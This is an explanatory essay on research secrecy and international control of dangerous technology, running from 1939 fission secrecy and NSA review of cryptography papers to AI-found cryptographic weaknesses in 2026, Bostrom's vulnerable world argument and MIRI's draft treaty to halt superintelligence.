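In January 1939 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published results that physicists soon recognized as fission, the splitting of uranium atoms by neutrons. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that if each splitting atom released more than one neutron, the reaction could multiply and perhaps power a bomb. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group, and raised the idea of keeping such results out of the journals.

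Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a Secret* (1976) describes an attempt to keep nuclear fission research secret in 1939. By March, Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi, working in separate teams at Columbia University, had found that uranium fission releases extra neutrons. They sent their papers to *Physical Review* but asked the journal to delay printing them. Frédéric Joliot's group in France had already published the same finding. In April the French replied that the proposal to withhold results was reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had reported related work in February. The Americans then published as well.

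On 22 April the French group published an estimate of 3.5 new neutrons per fission (the correct figure is about 2.5). Within days, two scientists in Hamburg told the German army that a nuclear explosive might be possible, and a physicist in Göttingen alerted the education ministry. In London, George Thomson began asking British officials for uranium. The paper prompted interest from several governments, but German physicists had Hahn's result and could have measured the number of neutrons themselves, so withholding the paper would probably have gained only months.

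American physicists tried again to keep results secret after the war began. In June 1940 two of them published the discovery of neptunium, the first element heavier than uranium. British scientists protested because the work pointed towards a second bomb material, plutonium. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organized a committee to which journal editors sent papers on uranium. If the committee advised against publication, the journal could record the date it had received the paper and print it after the war, so the author kept the credit. Nearly everyone cooperated. One paper on making plutonium, written in May 1940, appeared in 1946.

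The best evidence that this silence hurt Germany concerns graphite. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In 1940 Fermi's team found that very pure graphite would work, and Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi not to publish the measurement. Early in 1941 Walther Bothe measured German graphite in Heidelberg and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his samples were impure. The Germans relied instead on heavy water from a single plant in Norway, which Allied saboteurs and bombers attacked. Germany never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction.

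If Bothe had seen Fermi's figure, he might have looked for the impurity. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, pointed out the likely impurities, and the historian Mark Walker has argued that army officials knew purer graphite might work but thought it would cost too much. German officials decided in 1942 that a bomb would come too late for the war. Secrecy may therefore have denied Germany a cheaper route to a reactor, but it probably did not deny it a bomb.

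A rival can also learn something when scientists stop publishing. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. Early in 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant, he visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded to the discovery. He found no response, and noticed that the best-known physicists in the field had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin.

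Flerov's letter was not the first warning, since Soviet spies had already obtained British reports on the subject in 1941, and historians disagree about how much the letter mattered. Still, he reached the right answer by reading journals. The same reasoning is harder to apply to AI companies, because a gap on one topic only stands out if researchers still publish on related topics, and most of the leading companies now publish little about how they train any of their models.

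### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the American magazine The Progressive planned to print an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, on how hydrogen bombs work. Morland had pieced the account together from public sources and interviews, without access to secret documents. But American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it is conceived, even by a private citizen. The government sued, and on 26 March a federal judge, Robert Warren, barred publication. He reasoned that wrongly allowing the article could contribute to a nuclear war, which would be far worse than wrongly limiting the magazine's freedom.

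The ban lasted less than six months. A researcher working for the defence found reports on related subjects on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, one of the government's weapons laboratories. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected material on nuclear weapons, then gave his own account in a letter to a senator. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter on 16 September, the government dropped its case, and the magazine published Morland's article in November.

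By suing, the government also showed foreign weapons laboratories that Morland was close enough to the truth to worry about. Nobody has shown that the article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb. A country would first need a working fission bomb, and any country that had one would also have physicists able to work out the design as Morland did.

### Cryptographers and the NSA

Cryptographers, who design and break codes, tried a voluntary system. In 1978 the US government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, and withdrew it after protests. Bobby Inman, director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, then asked universities for a compromise. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers send their manuscripts to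 the NSA before publication. The NSA could request changes but not require them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

The NSA objected to few papers, and the practice faded as the field grew. Its weakness became obvious in 1989. Xerox agreed not to publish an encryption paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected, but someone who had received a copy for review passed it on, and an activist posted it on the internet.

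Two secrets from the 1970s suggest how long codebreakers could stay ahead of everyone else. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, worked out public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. By 1973 they had the version now called RSA, which three academics in Massachusetts reinvented and published in 1977. In 1974, designers at IBM knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published it in 1990.

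One secret lasted about 4 years and the other about 16, so there is no standard delay to plan around. Keeping differential cryptanalysis secret also hurt designers who did not know about it. IBM had built its own cipher to resist the attack, but designers elsewhere produced ciphers, such as Japan's FEAL, that were weak against it.

### Attackers, defenders and the balance between them

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out a general way to judge such cases. They were responding to a dispute about GPT-2, a text generator whose larger versions OpenAI withheld in February 2019 for fear of misuse. Critics used two arguments from software security, where researchers usually publish the flaws they find. The first is that attackers will find a flaw anyway, and the second is that defenders cannot fix a flaw they do not know about. Two master's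 students at Brown University rebuilt the model to prove the first point. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that these arguments work in software security because of particular facts about software, which may not hold elsewhere.

In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, a publication can help both attackers and defenders, and its effect on security depends on which it helps more. Attackers gain little if they would have found the result themselves or learned it from one another, or if they lack the skill and equipment to use it. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Lockheed's engineers were in a similar position when they read Ufimtsev's book on radar. Who benefits also depends on what is released. A new idea mostly helps strong groups, working code helps weaker ones, and model weights help people who could not afford the training.

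Publication helps defenders if it tells them something new, if it brings more people to work on a solution, and above all if a solution exists and can spread quickly and cheaply. Changing a website's code in one place, for example, is faster and cheaper than replacing every lock in a building.

Shevlane and Dafoe set aside the common argument that publishing a result does no harm because another group is about to publish the same thing. Every group in a field can say this, so Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask which rule they would like the whole field to follow. Their approach is right when a field can agree on a rule, as American physicists did in 1940. But in early 1939 Szilard had persuaded Fermi and not Joliot, and Fermi's silence in New York achieved nothing while Joliot was publishing in Paris. A laboratory that withholds a result when its competitors will not may lose the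 credit without keeping the result secret.

The framework also covers only effects on security. A paper could help attackers more than defenders and still be worth publishing for its benefits to medicine or the economy.

For AI, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than it would in software. AI can exploit ordinary habits that nobody can patch, such as recognizing people by voice. In one case, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. The conclusion fits the fake text and voices that worried people in 2020. Some of the most alarming AI results now concern software flaws, which can often be patched, so the argument for disclosure is stronger for those results than it was for GPT-2.

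### A software flaw and a centrifuge

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free program that many websites used to encrypt their connections. A Google researcher and a Finnish company found it independently at about the same time in the spring of 2014, when it was two years old. The timing suggests that attackers could have found it too. The maintainers announced the flaw and released a repair on the same day, 7 April.

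*The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) estimated that between 24 and 55 percent of popular secure websites were initially vulnerable, and found that about 3 percent still were two months later. It also reported that attackers were trying to use the flaw within a day of the announcement. Publication therefore helped both attackers and defenders, but most defenders acted quickly, and they could not have acted without being told. It made sense to keep the flaw secret for as long as it took to prepare the repair.

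As an example involving weapon design, Shevlane and Dafoe consider whether anyone should have published research on enriching uranium in the 1960s. Defenders could not have used the research, because there is no adequate protection against a nuclear bomb and knowing how a centrifuge works does not help anyone build a better shelter. Publication would have helped only states that wanted the bomb.

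Kemp's average of two years for a simple home-built centrifuge suggests that a published design would have saved a state with competent engineers at most about two years, and a state without such engineers could not have used it. Secrecy was still the right policy for centrifuges, but it could never have delayed their spread by much.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

AI companies faced these choices in 2026, when their models began to find weaknesses in codes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method meant to resist future quantum computers. According to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*, the attack cut the effort needed to break HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, and HAWK's developers withdrew it the next day. The case for publishing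 was very strong, because no production system used HAWK, so attackers gained nothing, and defenders avoided adopting a weak standard.

The next disclosure went less smoothly. In November Anthropic privately showed outside cryptographers and the US government results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the new "post-quantum" encryption standards. Rumours spread that AI had broken the internet's codes. When the papers came out on 30 November, they showed that the main attack needed a quantum computer and keys far larger than anyone uses. thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, quotes the critic Elliot Glazer as saying that weeks of secrecy had caused unnecessary panic. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, put more of the blame on people who commented before they had anything to read. Glazer was right that the secrecy had protected nothing, but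 Anthropic could be confident of that only after experts had checked the results.

A more serious finding was still secret. On 2 December the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The NSA and two other government offices said the discoveries did not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* adds that the NSA made the request before the public rumours and wanted only small, tightly defined teams to do such work, in close coordination with the agency.

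*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. The article, which interstice (2026) reposted on the forum LessWrong, reports that talks had been going on since the summer and had also involved Google, to a lesser extent. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the companies' work. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had paused.

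OpenAI and Anthropic responded on 5 December with a joint statement, which said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly told the government. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They announced no pause, and *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026) said the statement appeared to confirm that their tests were continuing.

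The statement cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure when a result threatens systems in use, but objects to slowing the research itself. She argues that people trust codes because experts have tried for decades to break them in the open, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay in one country or a few laboratories. (She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as her article discloses.)

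Goldwasser's objection is convincing if a pause is meant to slow other countries' research, because an American pause would not do that. It is weaker if the pause is meant to prevent theft, because a spy cannot steal a method that nobody has worked out. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, which suggests that a third laboratory of similar ability could too. The best Chinese models with public weights are some months behind the American ones, so a theft could save a Chinese laboratory about that much time.

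Keeping the results secret for some months could matter, because the fix, a switch to post-quantum encryption, already exists but is spreading slowly. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards. About 70 percent of internet traffic in Britain already has post-quantum protection, but the official American and British target for finishing the switch is the start of 2031. OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to move their systems in the first half of 2027, and the internet company Cloudflare has brought its deadline forward from 2029 to 2027.

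A rule proposed by the mathematician Michele Mosca explains the hurry. Let x be the number of years that information must stay private, y the number of years until an organization changes its encryption, and z the number of years until someone can break the old kind. The information is safe only if:

x + y < z

Suppose a hospital must keep its records private for ten years. If it changes its encryption in 2031, about four years from now, the old encryption has to hold for 14 years. If it changes in the middle of 2027, the old encryption has to hold for about ten and a half. Withholding the method of attack delays the day the old encryption can be broken, and a public warning gets people to replace it sooner, so it makes sense for the companies to do both. Neither step helps with messages that a foreign agency has already recorded, because no update can reach those copies. The NSA says that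 adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read it later.

Any codebreaker can also learn from the NSA's warning that weaknesses exist, and that they lie in mathematics the post-quantum standards do not share. According to thezvi, Google and Mozilla announced the day after the warning that they would move away from P-256, a widely used form of encryption key. A foreign codebreaker now has at least as much evidence as Flerov had in the library. But millions of organizations have to replace their encryption, and nobody could persuade them to do so without saying roughly why.

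### What restriction has cost science

Nobody has measured the harm a pause in cryptography research would do. The most relevant evidence comes from studies of earlier restrictions, some more similar to this case than others.

In June 2026, *Science* published the largest study of dual-use research, by Seok-beom Kwon, a professor at the South Korean university KAIST. Koo (2026), in *US tightens dual-use research rules, but study warns of chilling effect*, reports that the study covered about 600,000 papers. To find the dual-use ones, Kwon combined records of the US patent office's security reviews with data on the papers that patents cite. The dual-use papers had more scientific influence than ordinary ones. The share directly involving the US government fell from about 41 percent in 1981 to 22 percent in 2005, while the share involving foreign institutions rose from 35 to 54 percent.

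Kwon concludes that tighter American rules put a heavy burden on American science and add little security. The figures support the claim about security better than the claim about burden. A review that applies only to research with federal involvement would have missed more than three-quarters of these papers by 2005. The greater influence of dual-use papers indicates how much science could lose if rules slowed such research, but it doesn't measure how much any rule has slowed it. The gap in coverage is even larger for AI, because private companies fund most of the leading work.

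A review system also needs people to read the papers. To estimate the workload for biology, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, screened 52,713 papers from bioRxiv, a website where scientists post papers before journals review them. A keyword search picked out 2,361. An AI model flagged 232 of the latest 1,000 of these as potentially sensitive, based on their titles and abstracts. At that rate, all 2,361 would include about 550 flagged papers over two years, or roughly five a week.

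A small committee could read five papers a week. But the model gave reasonably consistent scores on only 8 of its 17 criteria, and it was especially inconsistent on details of weaponization and synthesis, where a reviewer would most want reliability. The model also did not process methods sections, which would contain more sensitive detail than abstracts.

Daniel Gross studied a much stricter system in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023). During the Second World War, the US patent office put secrecy orders on about 11,000 patent applications, mostly in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. Inventors could not disclose these inventions or seek patents abroad while the orders were in force. The government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended. Gross compared firms' patenting in the affected fields with their patenting in other fields, before and after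 the orders.

The secrecy orders kept the technology out of public view. But firms that received them moved their patenting into other fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960, about 15 years after the orders ended. Secrecy also made it harder for firms to sell the inventions and for other inventors to build on them.

The effect on later inventors probably applies to AI, because a researcher cannot improve a method without knowing that it exists. The commercial loss applies less well, because an AI company can keep its methods secret and still charge customers for the model's answers, while a wartime inventor under a secrecy order often could not sell the invention. Gross's result suggests that if the government ordered companies to keep cryptographic discoveries secret, some would move their researchers to less restricted subjects, leaving fewer people to find weaknesses before an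 enemy did.

The First World War provided a test on the scale of whole countries. Scientists in Britain, France and the United States lost most of their contact with German and Austrian colleagues in 1914, and after the war the Allies kept them out of international conferences and associations until 1926. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger compared scientists whose fields had depended on leading research from the other side with those whose fields had depended on leading research from home. The war disrupted everybody's work, so simply counting papers before and after 1914 would have confused the effects of the fighting with those of the boycott.

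Scientists who had relied on foreign research published fewer papers in top journals, did less work that earned Nobel nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The loss was twice as large for those who had relied on the most-cited 1 percent of research as for those who had relied on the most-cited 3 percent.

That last result is the most relevant to AI, because proposals for secrecy usually concern the most advanced work. It implies that withholding a few of the best papers could hurt other scientists more than withholding many average ones. It also implies that rivals would miss those papers most, which is why governments want to withhold them. But the boycott cut off entire countries for more than a decade, so it is much more like a split between American and Chinese AI researchers than a decision to withhold one method of breaking codes.

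The cost of secrecy is easier to estimate for a single project. Westwick estimates that security added perhaps 15 percent to the cost of the B-2 stealth bomber. The whole programme cost about $45 billion, so security would have accounted for nearly $6 billion of it, or roughly $280 million for each of the 21 aircraft. A security clearance could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take months, during which the company paid an employee who could not yet work on the aircraft. Classification also separated the designers from the workers who had to build their designs.

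Westwick also found advantages to secrecy. The F-117, the first stealth aircraft to enter service, went from contract to first flight in 31 months, partly because few auditors knew that it existed. Leaks were not always harmful. Published guesses at the B-2's radar cross-section ran from 5 square metres down to a millionth of a square metre. Detection range depends on the fourth root of the cross-section, so a Soviet analyst relying on the press would have had estimates of the bomber's detection range that differed by a factor of up to 47.

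Secrecy would cause different practical problems for an AI company. It would have no factory to guard, but it employs many foreign researchers who might not get clearances, and it improves its models by sharing results between teams. The political problem would be largely the same as in the stealth programme. Until the mid-1980s the Pentagon told only a few members of Congress about that programme, and they had to persuade the others to fund something they could not describe. If the NSA and a few companies decide privately which research should stop, most legislators will again be unable to judge whether the decision was right.

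## International agreements to limit dangerous research

Szilard could not keep fission out of the journals in 1939 because the French group went on publishing. A government or company that holds back AI research on its own has the same problem, since others can still publish. An international agreement would solve this in principle, because every country able to do the research would accept the same limits. The United States proposed such an agreement for nuclear energy less than a year after it bombed Hiroshima.

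### International ownership of nuclear energy

In January 1946 the US secretary of state asked a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal for a way to control nuclear energy. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, was the main author of the resulting *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

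Oppenheimer and the other consultants first looked for a workable system of inspection, but according to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they had to conclude that inspection could not be the main safeguard. If each country ran its own reactors and had only promised not to make bombs with them, every government would suspect the others, and the ban itself would tempt some to cheat.

The consultants therefore wanted to take the dangerous work away from governments. A new United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could produce bomb material. It would also do its own weapons research so that its staff could recognise threats. Countries could still operate power stations with fuel from the authority. Inspection would be simpler than under an ordinary ban, because any national plant that could produce bomb material would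 break the rules, whatever its owner intended.

The plan did not depend on secrecy. Its authors expected nuclear secrets to disappear once it was in full operation, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* warns that any effort to confine "the inquiring human mind" will fail. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, quotes the historian Alex Wellerstein's explanation that nobody could build a bomb without uranium, however much they knew. (Secrecy was leaking anyway. In August 1945 the US government published an account of the bomb project, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. By comparing two editions, Soviet readers also noticed that a remark about a problem with American reactors had disappeared.)

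Two of the plan's technical assumptions turned out to be wrong. Uranium was much more common than people thought in 1946, so nobody could have owned all of it. The consultants also believed the authority could treat reactor fuel to make it useless for bombs, but no treatment can do this.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the UN, but Baruch changed it first. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the main changes. Private companies would keep the mines. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no Security Council member could veto the punishment. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, and the United States would give up its bombs only later. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union held just two cards,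 its uranium reserves and its scientific progress, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied within days with a plan that put disarmament before international controls. All countries would destroy their nuclear weapons within three months, and the veto would stay. In December 1946 ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended it.

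### Why the plan failed

Baruch's changes are the usual explanation for the plan's failure, but Zaidi and Dafoe think any of several other causes would have been enough. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb. Documents in UMD Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable. American commanders wanted the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe. Many officials in Washington also expected the American monopoly to last for years, partly because they thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium, but the Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949.

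Inspection was the hardest problem. Inspectors with enough access to rule out a secret Soviet bomb would also have seen Soviet military weaknesses, which Stalin had good reason to hide from the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons. More skilful diplomacy could hardly have removed this conflict between transparency and security.

Nuclear arms control became easier only when countries could monitor one another's nuclear activities remotely, which Summerscales credits to satellites, earthquake sensors and air sampling. By the time Washington and Moscow agreed to limit their missiles in the 1970s, both also had large arsenals, so neither had to trust a rival with a monopoly. The IAEA is a weaker version of the international authority proposed in 1946, because it inspects nuclear material but does not own it.

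### The vulnerable world argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a much more general case for international control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been mostly good or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons need rare material and a large industry, but nobody knew this before physicists did the research. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a battery.

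The argument has four premises:

1. People will go on inventing things.
2. Some of the inventions within reach would let small groups, or governments pursuing their own interests, devastate civilization. Bostrom sets the bar at killing 15 percent of the world's people or halving its economic output for more than a decade.
3. Some of those able to do this would do it.
4. Police cannot reliably stop individuals in advance, and no world authority can make governments cooperate.

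If all four hold, devastation is extremely likely sooner or later. A little arithmetic shows why Bostrom thinks ordinary policing would not be enough. Suppose a million people could build such a weapon, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so that year is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

If the police stopped 99 percent of these attacks, the risk would fall to about 1 percent a year. The risk over a century would still be about 63 percent.

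Bostrom considers slowing dangerous research and changing people's motives, but doubts that either could be reliable enough alone. His other two remedies are far more effective policing and stronger global government. As an extreme example, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while software scans for signs of a forbidden weapon and alerts officers. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. He does not recommend building it, but argues that the world might need something like it to survive if someone invented a technology that would otherwise destroy civilization.

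The second premise is the easiest to doubt, because nobody has yet found a black ball. In the cases that historians know best, weapons were hard to make even for people with good instructions. Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed even though the group had money and trained scientists. AI weakens this objection to the extent that a model can provide missing skill, but a model cannot provide materials such as plutonium.

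Surveillance would also produce many false alarms. If 1,000 people among 8 billion were plotting an attack, and the software wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000 each year, officers would have to investigate about 800,000 innocent people to find the 1,000. They would probably search homes and detain people on weak evidence, or start ignoring the alarms.

The most serious objection to mass surveillance is that a government that could watch everyone could also crush all opposition, perhaps permanently. Bostrom acknowledges this danger. He uses "black ball" to mean a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. But someone who thinks permanent tyranny is about as likely as a black ball, and about as bad, has no reason to accept surveillance as a remedy.

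The urn is also a misleading picture of research because scientists do not choose projects at random, and funders can pay for a vaccine before anyone works on the virus it protects against. Bostrom himself favours developing protective technologies first. This supports limiting particular lines of research, as the recent AI proposals would, much better than it supports monitoring everyone.

### What existing agreements can do

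*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five sets of security agreements to see what an AI agreement could copy. Their powers differ, and each has had a serious failure.

| Agreement or body | Main powers | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Inspects nuclear sites and reports violations to the UN Security Council | An Iranian opposition group, not inspectors, exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002 |
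| START treaties on US and Russian nuclear arms | Each side inspects the other and watches by satellite | Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023 |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Inspects sites, sometimes at short notice, and oversees the destruction of stocks | Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Agrees export control lists | One member can block any change |
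| Biological Weapons Convention | Bans the weapons and collects reports from members | The Soviet Union ran a secret programme that employed over 50,000 people |

The agreement on biological weapons is the most troubling precedent for AI. The Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, yet it ran a weapons programme from 1973 to 1991, and Western governments learned the programme's true size only when two of its scientists defected. The convention has no inspectors, and its support office has had a permanent staff of three. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to verify compliance. Wasil and colleagues report two American objections, that inspectors might expose company secrets and that a country could still hide weapons work in legitimate laboratories it did not have to declare. Both could be true, because a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes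 weapons.

Chemical weapons inspectors have stronger formal powers. Any member can demand an inspection of another member's site with as little as 12 hours' notice, and the accused country cannot refuse. Only a three-quarters vote of the organisation's council can stop the inspection. But no country has ever demanded one, and when investigators found violations in Syria by other means, Russia protected the Syrian government in the Security Council.

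The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can report a country for a violation, but they depend on other governments to punish it. Agreements can also end when relations between countries worsen. The last START treaty expired in February 2026. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, while IAEA inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying.

Wasil and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement would need inspection, technical staff who can keep up with the field, and some benefit for countries that join, such as the technical help the IAEA gives its members. These lessons are sensible, but five cases cannot show which feature made an agreement succeed, because governments tend to accept strict inspection only when they already want the agreement to work.

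### A draft agreement to stop superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that believes superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, would probably cause human extinction. In November 2025 its researchers published the full text of a possible treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades.

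The first set of limits covers training, measured by the total number of operations:

| Training operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer reports its code and data in advance, and US and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| More than 10²³ to train an existing model further | Banned |

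These limits are very low by current standards. The American export-control entry on model weights, which the government has since withdrawn, started at 10²⁶ training operations, a hundred times the threshold of the proposed ban. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and would have been illegal under the ban.

A second limit would require anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep the chips in a monitored building. Scher and colleagues chose this number to fit the training limits. At half of their top speed on 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Small groups could therefore do modest work without monitoring, but a forbidden training run would be impractically slow.

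### Why the draft also restricts research

Limits on computing power would not hold for long if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall threefold each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations now would need this many after five years:

10²⁶ ÷ 3⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²³

That is below the threshold of the proposed ban. After a few more years, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary home computers. Progress can also be sudden. By the same estimate, the single paper that introduced the transformer cut the required operations by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of average progress.

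The draft would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose models, on training methods that work outside monitored buildings, and on designing and manufacturing better AI chips. An international office would classify this research as either controlled, meaning governments would monitor it, or prohibited. Countries could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or weather models, would stay legal.

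This is almost the reverse of the 1946 plan, which would have controlled material and let knowledge spread. It is also much harder to define. The 2017 transformer paper was about one particular application, machine translation. To stop it, an official reading it before publication would have had to guess that the same design would soon power general-purpose models. A rule broad enough to stop the paper without that guess would also have stopped a great many harmless ones.

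Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could build on existing laws. Their US examples are the deemed export rule, patent secrecy orders and the nuclear secrecy law invoked in the *Progressive* case.

The deemed export rule is useful in principle because it can treat a conversation in a laboratory as a transfer. But it would need drastic changes, since it lets Americans share unclassified technology freely with one another and its exemption for fundamental research covers most work that scientists intend to publish. The draft, by contrast, would ban an American professor from teaching a prohibited method to American students. Congress would have to pass a new law, and opponents would challenge it as a limit on free speech, an issue that neither the *Progressive* case nor the Bernstein case settled.

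### Enforcement

The United States and China would be the first members of the agreement's executive council, and each could veto its decisions. If someone reported a secret project, the council could order an inspection within 24 hours, but either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The chemical weapons treaty avoids this problem by requiring a large majority to stop an inspection. Scher and colleagues expect both governments to rely on their own intelligence agencies as well. That would help, but a spy agency's suspicions are less persuasive to other countries than a visit by inspectors.

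A country that broke the rules would first face measures such as sanctions. If these failed, any member could sabotage its AI projects or destroy its data centres by military force, and the other members would promise not to treat this as aggression. The same would apply to countries that had never joined.

Allowing the use of force is the most dangerous part of the draft treaty. An attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war, and the attacker might be acting on mistaken intelligence. Scher and colleagues regard force as a last resort and would require the attacker to state publicly what it is doing and when it will stop. They accept these risks because they think the alternative could be human extinction, and they frame their argument around a 10 percent chance of it. A reader who thinks the danger is a hundred times smaller could reasonably prefer no treaty.

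### What inspectors could check

In June 2026, Scher returned to the hardest part of the draft and listed 28 ways to check whether people are obeying limits on AI research. These checks work best on organizations that have declared themselves. Software could review a company's code for forbidden experiments and show inspectors only the suspicious parts, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors could also examine every large training run on monitored chips for methods that nobody has published or approved. This would prevent a team from using the world's biggest data centres to exploit a discovery it had made in secret.

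To detect secret projects, Scher relies most on whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. The Soviet biological programme supports this choice, since defectors exposed it when the treaty could not. But the first of them left 16 years after the programme began, and an AI agreement might not have that much time. Scher would therefore offer informants money, anonymity, and asylum for their families.

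The number of people to watch is fairly small. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to advance the most capable AI models. Most people obey the law, and few investors would fund illegal research. Scher guesses that a ban would cut total research effort to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, but stresses that this is speculative.

Scher also concedes that about half of the new methods behind two well-known models came from experiments that needed less computing power than eight H100s provide, and knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem, and acknowledges that several of the other tools do not yet exist in a usable form and that nobody can reliably establish the most a given model can do.

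The estimate of the number of researchers may not stay useful either. A secret project now needs both experts and chips, and the experts might reveal it. Once AI systems can do most of the research, such a project will need only chips and a good enough model. AI companies were already working towards this when Scher wrote. Scher also warns that governments could use the same tools to spy on critics or suppress legitimate science.

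### The proposals and the four conditions

Plutonium is the standard to which people usually compare AI, so it helps to set the two parts of the draft beside it.

| Condition | Plutonium | Large training runs | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials can define it | Yes, by weight | Yes, by operations, though ability is harder to measure | Only roughly |
| Few parties hold it | Yes | Yes, for the largest | No, thousands of people have the skills |
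| Someone can detect it | Usually, at declared sites | Yes, in large data centres | Often not, if the experiments are small |
| The holders agree to limits | Most countries do | Not yet | Not yet |

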